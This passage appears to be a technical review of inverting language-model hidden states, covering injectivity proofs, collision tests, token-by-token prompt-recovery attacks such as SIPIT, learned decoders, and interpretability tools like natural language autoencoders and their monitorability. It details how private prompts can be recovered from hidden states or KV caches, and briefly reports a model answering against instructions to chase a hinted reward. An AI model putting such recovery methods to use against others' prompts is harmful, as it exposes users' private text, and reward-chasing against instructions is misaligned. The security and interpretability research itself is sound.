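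To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts and consider *h*(θ), the squared distance between their last-token states when the model's weights are θ. They show that *h* is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point a power series gives its exact value. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. For example, (*w*² − 4)² is zero only at *w* = 2 and *w* = −2. The ReLU step in AlexNet, max(0, *w*), is zero for every negative *w*, so it is not analytic and the argument doesn't cover it. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, use analytic functions instead.

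One set of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that *h* is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's vector straight through to the end separate them. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position. The set of weights that make the two prompts collide therefore has zero volume, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in it.

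Training could still undo this if it moved a whole region of weights onto the collision set. In a toy model with one weight θ and loss θ²/2, one gradient descent step of size 1 sends every starting weight to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with step sizes below 1, a step on a language model's loss can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after every step, and the probability of a collision stays at zero.

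Single layers lose information. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's numbers, so (1, 2, 6) and (2, 3, 7) come out the same. As with ReLU, this matters only if two prompts produce such a pair of vectors. There are finitely many prompts, and so finitely many pairs, and a finite number of collision sets without volume still have no volume when combined. This last step would fail with a continuum of inputs. The image searches let every pixel take any value in a range, and no continuous function can turn 154,587 freely varying numbers into 1,000 scores without giving some different inputs the same scores. Stored photographs use only 256 levels per colour, so they also form a finite set, but so many of them are nearly identical that tiny differences in their scores would hardly help to tell them apart.

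The proof also treats weights as real numbers. Computers store them with limited precision, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, so the possible weights form a finite grid with no volume, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Von Strauss's version of the proof also doesn't cover low-precision training or the common practice of clipping large gradients. The theorem is a good reason to expect no collisions among the prompts people write, but it can't rule them out in an actual model.

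For some models, a count of bits shows that some prompts must share a last-token state, so that state can't identify every prompt the model accepts. The last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. One token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible states, and the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all of these long prompts are meaningless strings, however.

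### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, about 5 billion pairs per layer. They found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions among the roughly 343 billion pairs this produced for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google.

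Random prompts are an easy test because two of them usually differ in almost every token. A harder test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" regardless of the passage, so it can be predicted without using the passage. Yet in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 6.2 apart. The last state evidently keeps traces of earlier text that aren't needed to predict the next token, much as AlexNet's class scores kept information about an object's position.

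Distances between states generally grew with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues take to mean that deeper layers separate prompts more sharply. But most of this growth probably occurs because the states themselves get longer. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the length of the states increases with depth, while the distances between close neighbours stay roughly constant relative to that length. The increase from a gap of 0.001 in the first layer to 0.620 in the last therefore probably overstates how much better the last layer separates prompts.

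Von Strauss also rounded the hidden states of 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. Rounding each number to 8 bits caused no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude because each layer used a single scale, set by the largest number in any state, so a few extreme values could make many ordinary ones round to zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits instead and found no collisions. This is a much milder test because it changes the model slightly but leaves its states as precise as before.

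### Checking one token at a time

The proof's title, "Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible", is mathematically correct, but distinct states don't by themselves make a prompt easy to find, just as distinct hashes don't make their inputs easy to find. Hidden states are easier to invert than hashes because, in a decoder-only model, later tokens don't affect earlier states. Someone who has the states at all positions can therefore recover the tokens one at a time, starting with the first.

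Thomas, Zahran and colleagues described this attack in May 2025 in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. In their conference paper *Hidden No More* (2025), they called it conceptually simple and said they knew of no earlier description. Nikolaou and colleagues published their version, SIPIT, in October 2025.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, a, b and c, and the secret prompt is "c a b". The attacker has the prompt's three hidden states at some layer. The attacker runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "c" reproduces the first state. Next, the attacker runs "c a", "c b" and "c c" and finds that only "c a" reproduces the second state. A third round recovers "b" in the same way. This takes at most 9 checks, although there are 27 possible three-token prompts.

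Recovering a prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens takes at most *T* × *V* checks, while the number of possible prompts is *V* to the power *T*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 1,005,140 checks, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

SIPIT uses gradients to choose the order in which it tests tokens. It replaces the unknown token with an adjustable vector and changes that vector by gradient descent to bring the state at that position closer to the target. After each step, it rounds the vector to the nearest untested token. If the model then reproduces the target state, within a small tolerance, SIPIT accepts the token. Otherwise it rules the token out and continues. A wrong rounding therefore adds one check, whereas Song and Raghunathan's softmax search rounded only at the end and had to keep the result.

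Thomas and colleagues instead order the tokens by the probability a language model assigns to each one given the text recovered so far. Their search tried about 100 tokens per position on average, while SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary, which is roughly 270 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Recovering a 50-token prompt with their search usually took around two minutes.

The order in which SIPIT tries candidate tokens doesn't depend on which text is likely. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on random strings of 100 tokens, it recovered all of them, averaging 107 seconds per string, compared with 129 seconds for Wikipedia text. SIPIT's reconstructions therefore don't depend on a prior, unlike the output of every learned decoder since Dosovitskiy and Brox.

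In the other method, the language model is meant to affect only the search's speed, but a shortcut occasionally lets it change the answer. Thomas and colleagues accept the first token whose state lies within a threshold of the target, because different hardware produces slightly different rounding errors. In prompts with odd formatting or an accidentally repeated word, the language model sometimes proposed a wrong token that fell within the threshold before the right one was tested. Trying the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would prevent this but take much more computation.

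Such errors were rare. Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers of each of two models. They recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma 2 2B and at least 99.7% from Llama 3.1 8B.

### What SIPIT was compared with

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, including ten random strings. It recovered all 100 prompts, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long. A third method, HardPrompts, ran for more than 6,100 seconds per prompt and recovered nothing.

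The comparison with HardPrompts is not very fair. HardPrompts was designed for models that handle both images and text, to find any prompt that matches a given target well rather than one particular prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues replaced its objective with the distance between hidden states and allowed it a quarter of *T* × *V* steps, about 251,000. But HardPrompts adjusts all the tokens together, so an error in the first token disturbs the states at every later position. Its failure illustrates how much recovering tokens one at a time, in order, helps, but most earlier searches would have illustrated this equally well.

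The random-order search is the better baseline because it differs from SIPIT only in the order in which it tries candidates, so the 139-fold gain comes from the gradient. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't compare SIPIT with the method of Thomas and colleagues, which would have been the most informative comparison. They say that method must score every token before choosing one, but its published algorithm stops at the first token within the threshold.

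SIPIT has a guarantee that the other method lacks. For a given prompt prefix, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate next tokens produce. If the errors in the stolen states are smaller than Δ/2, and the matching tolerance lies between the error size and Δ/2, only the right token can match.

### Keeping the search continuous

Słowikowski and Majewski also work through the prompt position by position, but they round only once per token. For each position, their program adjusts a vector for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps without testing any real tokens. Then it tests the tokens nearest to the vector, in order of distance, and keeps the first one that reproduces the target state. If none does, it keeps the nearest one and moves on. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small on the same 100 ten-token prompts.

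| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous search, up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| Continuous search, up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

On larger samples, the two continuous settings recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts and 97.5% of 200. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gain to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with the number of candidates fixed at 2,000, running 2,000 steps brought exact recovery to about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for half of the gain or more. Since 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the method comes fairly close to trying every token in the hardest cases.

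The tokens it most often got wrong were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors of common function words lie close together, so a small error is enough to pick the wrong one. They conclude that names, numbers and technical terms leak most easily. The explanation is plausible, but they counted failures without dividing by how often each token occurs. These tokens are among the most common in English, so they would probably top the list even if every token were equally hard to recover.

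The program can commit to a wrong token, so Słowikowski and Majewski run each chosen token back through the model and add up the squared errors in the resulting states. For a correct reconstruction, the total stays around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token it jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger. Vec2Text's re-embedding is the same kind of check, but it separates near misses from exact texts far less clearly. Because there is a state for every position, the error also shows where the reconstruction first went wrong. SIPIT needs this signal less because it accepts only tokens that match.

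### Whether depth protects a prompt

Reconstructions from AlexNet got worse with depth, and many researchers expected the same of language models. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. They had the states at every position but searched for all the tokens together. One of their methods adjusts the token vectors directly and rounds them at the end. The other, for deeper layers, builds each token vector from 4,096 fixed basis vectors and adjusts only their bounded weights, which keeps the gradients stable. A softmax search like Song and Raghunathan's recovered no tokens, even from layer 2.

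| Layer | Search | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Exact recovery falls steadily with depth, as one would expect from the image work. Dong and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt their suggestion that deep states contain less of the input. At layer 8, one search recovered 6.1% of prompts exactly and another recovered 48.2% from the same states. Dong and colleagues trace the difference to the gradients, which in the direct search had grown to about 10¹² by that layer. Token F1 was also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. By the data processing inequality, the states at layer 24 can't contain more information about the prompt than those at layer 16, so they must have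 been easier for this search to use.

Depth barely affects token-by-token checking. In Llama 3.1 8B, Thomas and colleagues recovered 100% of prompts from layer 1 and 99.7% from layer 26. SIPIT's running time on GPT-2 rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, even for prompts of up to 200 tokens. Dong and colleagues used Llama 2, a different model with the same basic architecture. Depth evidently makes it harder to find all the tokens together by gradient descent, but the prompt can still be identified from the states. Song and Raghunathan's 2020 results on BERT suggested the same.

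Recovery also depended heavily on the model. On their longest medical and coding prompts, Dong and colleagues recovered most of the tokens from Llama 3 but never a whole prompt. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, they exactly recovered 64% of the prompts in one set of long coding tasks. They suspect the gap comes from a small difference in how the two models compute attention, but they didn't test this.

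Some of the errors on Llama 3 look easy to fix. In one prompt, the search returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the vector for "boyfriend" was nearest to the optimised one. The right token was third nearest. Running the nearest few tokens through the model, as Słowikowski and Majewski do, would probably have caught the mistake.

### Without the weights, or with only one vector

Both SIPIT and the attack of Thomas and colleagues need the hidden states at every position. A server that runs the later layers of a split model receives these states. Ordinary providers also keep a *KV cache*, which stores vectors computed from each token's hidden states so that the model needn't reprocess the prompt for every new word. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cache of a single layer was enough to recover the prompt, because its entries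 correspond one to one to the tokens.

The attacker also needs the target model's exact weights, because the search is much less accurate with similar ones. Dong and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3 to imitate the hidden states of a medical model derived from Llama 3, then ran their search on the copy. It scored a token F1 of 43 on a collection of mental health questions. When the target was Llama 3 itself, so the search used the true weights, it scored 91 on long questions from that collection.

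A learned decoder can recover prompts without access to the model's weights. Dong and colleagues trained a T5 to translate all the hidden states from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B back into text. It exactly recovered 61% of prompts that resembled its training data and averaged 26 tokens, but only 13% of prompts from another collection, which averaged 89 tokens. A learned decoder brings back the dependence on training data that SIPIT avoids.

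Recovering the prompt is much harder for an attacker who has only the last-token state. By the theorem, that state almost certainly belongs to only one prompt, but it depends on every token, so the attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, the attacker must again choose among 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

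Small distances between states also matter more in a search from the last state alone. SIPIT only has to distinguish tokens that follow the same beginning, and their states are well separated. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the closest two of 1,000 possible next tokens produced states 1.85 apart on average. A last-state search has to distinguish whole prompts, including pairs like the one in Llama 3.1 8B whose first-layer states were 0.001 apart. Rounding or a little noise could make such a pair impossible to tell apart.

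The evidence that longer prompts are harder to distinguish is less clear. Von Strauss found that the distance between two prompts' hidden states, divided by the number of tokens that differ, shrinks as prompts get longer. But the measurements came from random pairs of prompts, which differ at nearly every position, so the number of differing tokens grows with length. The ratio would therefore fall even if changing one word moved the state as far in a long prompt as in a short one. Distances between nearest neighbours, relative to the norms of the states, stayed fairly stable from 16 to 512 tokens.

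Researchers still use learned decoders when they have only a single hidden state. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) starts from one hidden state of 2,048 numbers, which the attacker estimates from physical measurements of the device. A small network expands it into 48 vectors, and a T5 trained on public prompts generates the text from them, much as Vec2Text's base model does. The paper calls the result semantic recovery, which is a more modest aim than recovering the exact prompt.

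Recovering text from an embedding is the same kind of problem. The theorem nearly applies to models that use the last token's vector. The proof doesn't cover mean pooling, and in many encoders each token also affects the vectors of earlier tokens. In each case, the attacker has one vector for the whole text and can't check tokens one at a time. Vec2Text can still recover most short passages exactly, but few longer ones.

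## What a reconstruction shows about what a model retains and uses

SIPIT recovers random strings from hidden states as reliably as it recovers Wikipedia text. Its success shows that a hidden state depends on every token in the prompt, but it doesn't show which tokens matter for the model's answer. That difference is irrelevant to someone protecting a private prompt, but someone trying to understand the model has to distinguish between information being present in a representation, a particular decoder being able to extract it, and the model using it.

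Information is *present* if knowing the representation reduces one's uncertainty about it. A proof can show that information is present, as the injectivity theorem does for prompts, and so can a decoder that recovers it better than its prior alone would allow. To show that a detail is absent, one needs inputs that differ in that detail but have the same representation; a decoder's failure to recover it isn't enough.

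Information is *extractable* with a given decoder if that decoder recovers it from new examples. Song and Raghunathan's direct search recovered almost none of the words from BERT embeddings, while their other methods recovered about half from the same embeddings. Even a successful decoder may infer a detail from something else, as when decoders coloured grass green from greyscale features. The safest check is to change only that detail and see whether the reconstruction changes to match, as with the recoloured apples.

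A model *uses* information in a representation if changing that information changes the output. A reconstruction can't show this, however accurate it is, because the decoder is a separate network and may use information that the model's later layers don't. The evidence has to come from altering the representation and running the rest of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature associated with Texas and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

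### Different pictures with the same scores

Image researchers reconstructed the same image several times to find which details have little effect on a network's output. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five pictures from one photograph's class scores and called them practically equivalent for the network. The differences between such pictures have little effect on the scores. They also made several reconstructions of the flamingo, and those from the deepest layers showed several birds. The reconstructions varied more with depth, which they took as a sign that deeper layers are invariant to larger deformations.

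The features may still encode some of the differences between these pictures, though. They matched the target only approximately, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder later recovered rough positions from the same layers. A property shared by all the pictures is also weak evidence that the network retains that property. All five are smooth, for instance, because the search penalised roughness.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced pictures whose scores match exactly. They built a classifier that one can run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image and determines the image completely, but only 1,000 of them serve as class scores, and the classification ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one photograph, A, and the remaining numbers from another, B, and ran the network backwards:

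*x* = F⁻¹(scores of A, remaining numbers of B)

The result looks like B but has exactly the same scores as A, so the network gives it the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, slightly fewer than the 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, with scores that matched approximately.

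In this network, the last layer contains information that the classification doesn't use. One can reconstruct the image perfectly from that layer, yet nearly all of the layer has no effect on the classification.

The result is compatible with Dosovitskiy and Brox's recovery of an apple's colour from 1,000 scores, because how much can be recovered from a representation depends on which inputs are possible. Among real photographs, certain scores tend to go with certain colours and shapes, and a decoder can learn these regularities. Jacobsen and colleagues' composites break them by pairing one photograph's scores with another's content. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute their result to the usual training objective, which does not push a classifier to use every feature that distinguishes the classes once a few predict the label well.

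### Sentences with nearly the same state

Sampling exact pre-images doesn't work for a language model's hidden states, because if every prompt has its own state, the only exact pre-image is the prompt itself, and there is nothing to compare it with. Huang and colleagues therefore sample near pre-images and look for what these prompts have in common. They reason that later layers can pick up a large difference between two states more easily than a tiny one.

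The answer depends on the threshold ε. Suppose that the prompt is "the nurse called the doctor" and that a few other sentences have states at these invented distances from it:

| Sentence | Distance |
|---|---|
| the nurse called the doctor | 0 |
| the nurse phoned the doctor | 0.03 |
| the doctor called the nurse | 0.08 |
| the surgeon washed her hands | 0.25 |
| the ward needs more beds | 0.30 |
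| the bank raised its fees | 0.90 |

The same state seems to encode more detail as ε gets smaller. With ε = 0.5, the first five sentences are near pre-images, and they share only a medical setting. With ε = 0.1, three remain, and the state seems to encode a call between a nurse and a doctor, but not who called whom. With ε = 0.05, it seems to encode who called whom, but not the choice between "called" and "phoned". With ε = 0.01, only the original remains, so the state seems to encode the exact words.

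Huang and colleagues found the same effect in a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. For one vector computed from 550 + 737, a threshold below 0.009 gives the reading that the first number starts with 5 and the second with 7. A slightly larger threshold allows the two digits to swap places, and an even larger one gives only the reading that one of the numbers starts with 5. They point out that these readings are compatible and differ only in detail. But one often wants to know the level of detail. They also chose thresholds that gave coherent concepts, which may favour tidy readings. They treat each reading as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

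There are too many possible inputs to check, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs from a state. To get varied samples rather than the single best guess an attacker would want, they add noise to the state and sample less probable tokens more often. They then run every sample through the original model and measure its distance from the target. This check removes unsuitable inputs, but it can't recover suitable ones that the decoder never generates. That is the greater danger, because the remaining samples would have too much in common and the state would seem to hold more information than it does. For the addition task, Huang and colleagues computed the decoder's probability for every possible input and found that it neglected none near the target.

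### From a reading to a test

The paper's most detailed example is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. The model was right 99.5% of the time.

For an input with three g's, Huang and colleagues first examined the state at the "g" after the bar. After the first layer's attention step, all the near pre-images had "g" as the letter to count, but some contained three g's and others four. The layer then passes each state through a small network, and after this step only inputs with three g's were still near pre-images. In the second layer, at the colon where the model makes its prediction, inputs with three c's or three m's were also near pre-images, so the state there retained the count but little information about which letter was counted.

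This suggests that the model counts at the letter after the bar and then copies the count to the colon. Huang and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the model on a second input that differed by one letter before the bar, copied a vector from that run into the original run, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the second input's count. Replacing the attention output at either the letter or the colon alone produced the whole effect. Once the letter's vector had been replaced, replacing the colon's as well added almost nothing, as expected if the colon only passes the count on.

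A decoder can extract information from the addition model's states that the model doesn't use. For 982 + 347, the decoder's eight closest samples for the state at the plus sign all had first numbers beginning with 98, so the state seems to encode those digits. But the states that different inputs produce at this position are never more than 0.0184 apart, so at the usual threshold of 0.1 every possible input is a near pre-image. When Huang and colleagues replaced the state with its average over the test set, the model's predictions hardly changed.

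Near pre-images can also expose a model's mistakes. In GPT-2 XL, the near pre-images of one vector all seemed to concern Canada. They included "York University", which is in Canada, and not "University of York", which is in England, but they also included "U of York". Given the prompt "U of York is located in", the model ranked "Toronto" second among possible next words, after "the". With "University of York" in the prompt instead, "Toronto" was not in the top twelve.

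### Turning a conversation into a search query

Cheng, Mao and Dou (2024), in *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding*, used Vec2Text for interpretation instead of attack. They studied search systems that embed a whole conversation as one vector and fetch the passages with the nearest vectors. They wanted to find out what each vector made the system search for, not to recover the conversation, which they already had.

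Such a system typically starts from an encoder for single queries and trains a copy of it on conversations. The passage vectors stay fixed, so both encoders have to produce vectors that work with the same passage vectors. Cheng and colleagues trained Vec2Text on the single-query encoder and applied it to the conversation's vector. The output is one self-contained query that the single-query encoder maps close to the conversation's vector, in effect a near pre-image under a different encoder.

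In one conversation about Washington, the last question was about the best time to visit the reflecting pools. The method returned the same question with "In Washington D.C." added at the start and "(like the Smithsonian Museum)" at the end. To make the output more readable, the method had started from a version of the question rewritten by a model with access to the conversation, so "Washington" could have come from that rewrite. But a version of the method that used only the vector also named the city, so the vector did contain it.

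Cheng and colleagues checked whether the recovered query finds relevant passages as well as the original vector does, which is closer to a test of use than comparing the wording. For one type of encoder, a ranking score out of 100 fell from 74.9 to 74.2 on one collection and stayed at 54.7 on another. But equal averages don't show that the query and the vector find the same passages. In the Washington example, the original vector scored 68.1 on another ranking measure, while three recovered queries with almost the same wording scored 68.1, 47.9 and 20.2.

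### Scoring a description by reconstruction

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a hidden state instead of recovering the input. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a hidden state *h* and writes a description in English. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and outputs a vector *ĥ*. Both first train on summaries of texts written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when *ĥ* is close to *h*, while the reconstructor trains to bring it closer. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

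1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Reconstructing the hidden state from the verbaliser's description resembles the re-embedding in Vec2Text, but is a weaker check. Vec2Text puts its guess through the original encoder, so a match shows that the guessed text has an embedding close to the target. The reconstructor is trained together with the verbaliser, so a good score shows only that the two networks have learned the same mapping between descriptions and hidden states. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description that scores well contains enough information to identify the hidden state but may still explain it wrongly.

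The easiest way to score well would be to copy the input, but an exact pre-image doesn't show which parts of the input are important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and trained on longer texts, so copying everything was impossible. They also warn that the verbaliser might infer things that the hidden state doesn't contain. A leading question could make this worse. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore uses one model to reconstruct a text from the hidden state without access to the question, and another to answer the question from that text alone.

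False descriptions can also score well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, replaced Claude's initial summaries with deliberately false ones. After training on a small Qwen model, the version that started from false summaries scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version. Yet 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary version was also mostly wrong, and reinforcement learning reduced its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may explain much of their score. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about that word scored 0.67.

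Training removed some nonsense. When every initial summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, because it was the same for every text and used up space without helping to identify anything. A false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn to use it as a code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well reconstruction separates better descriptions from worse ones. For 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the test compared how close each vector was to the real hidden state. The verbaliser's own description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than copies with one claim changed to a false one in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard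 error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing. The test also depends on the original description being true, which the forum post's results give reason to doubt.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 training steps, while the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how a model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction to stay in the description. A description may omit something because the hidden state lacks it, because the score doesn't reward mentioning it, or because the verbaliser hasn't yet learned to report it.

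Descriptions can still reveal information that a model doesn't use when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its hidden states than from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a description mentions by editing the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description of its state mentioned a rhyme ending in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. The edit worked roughly half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

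Adding a vector for "mouse" might simply make the word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even ones would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the state, led to more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that this part of the state can affect the answer, but not that it is a belief.

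Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal what a model relied on. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option, then one with the square marking a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether the answer changed. A second model predicted whether it would change from a description of the hidden state at the mark. The accuracy of these predictions stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and no change to the method raised it substantially. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about how the model would have responded to a different prompt.
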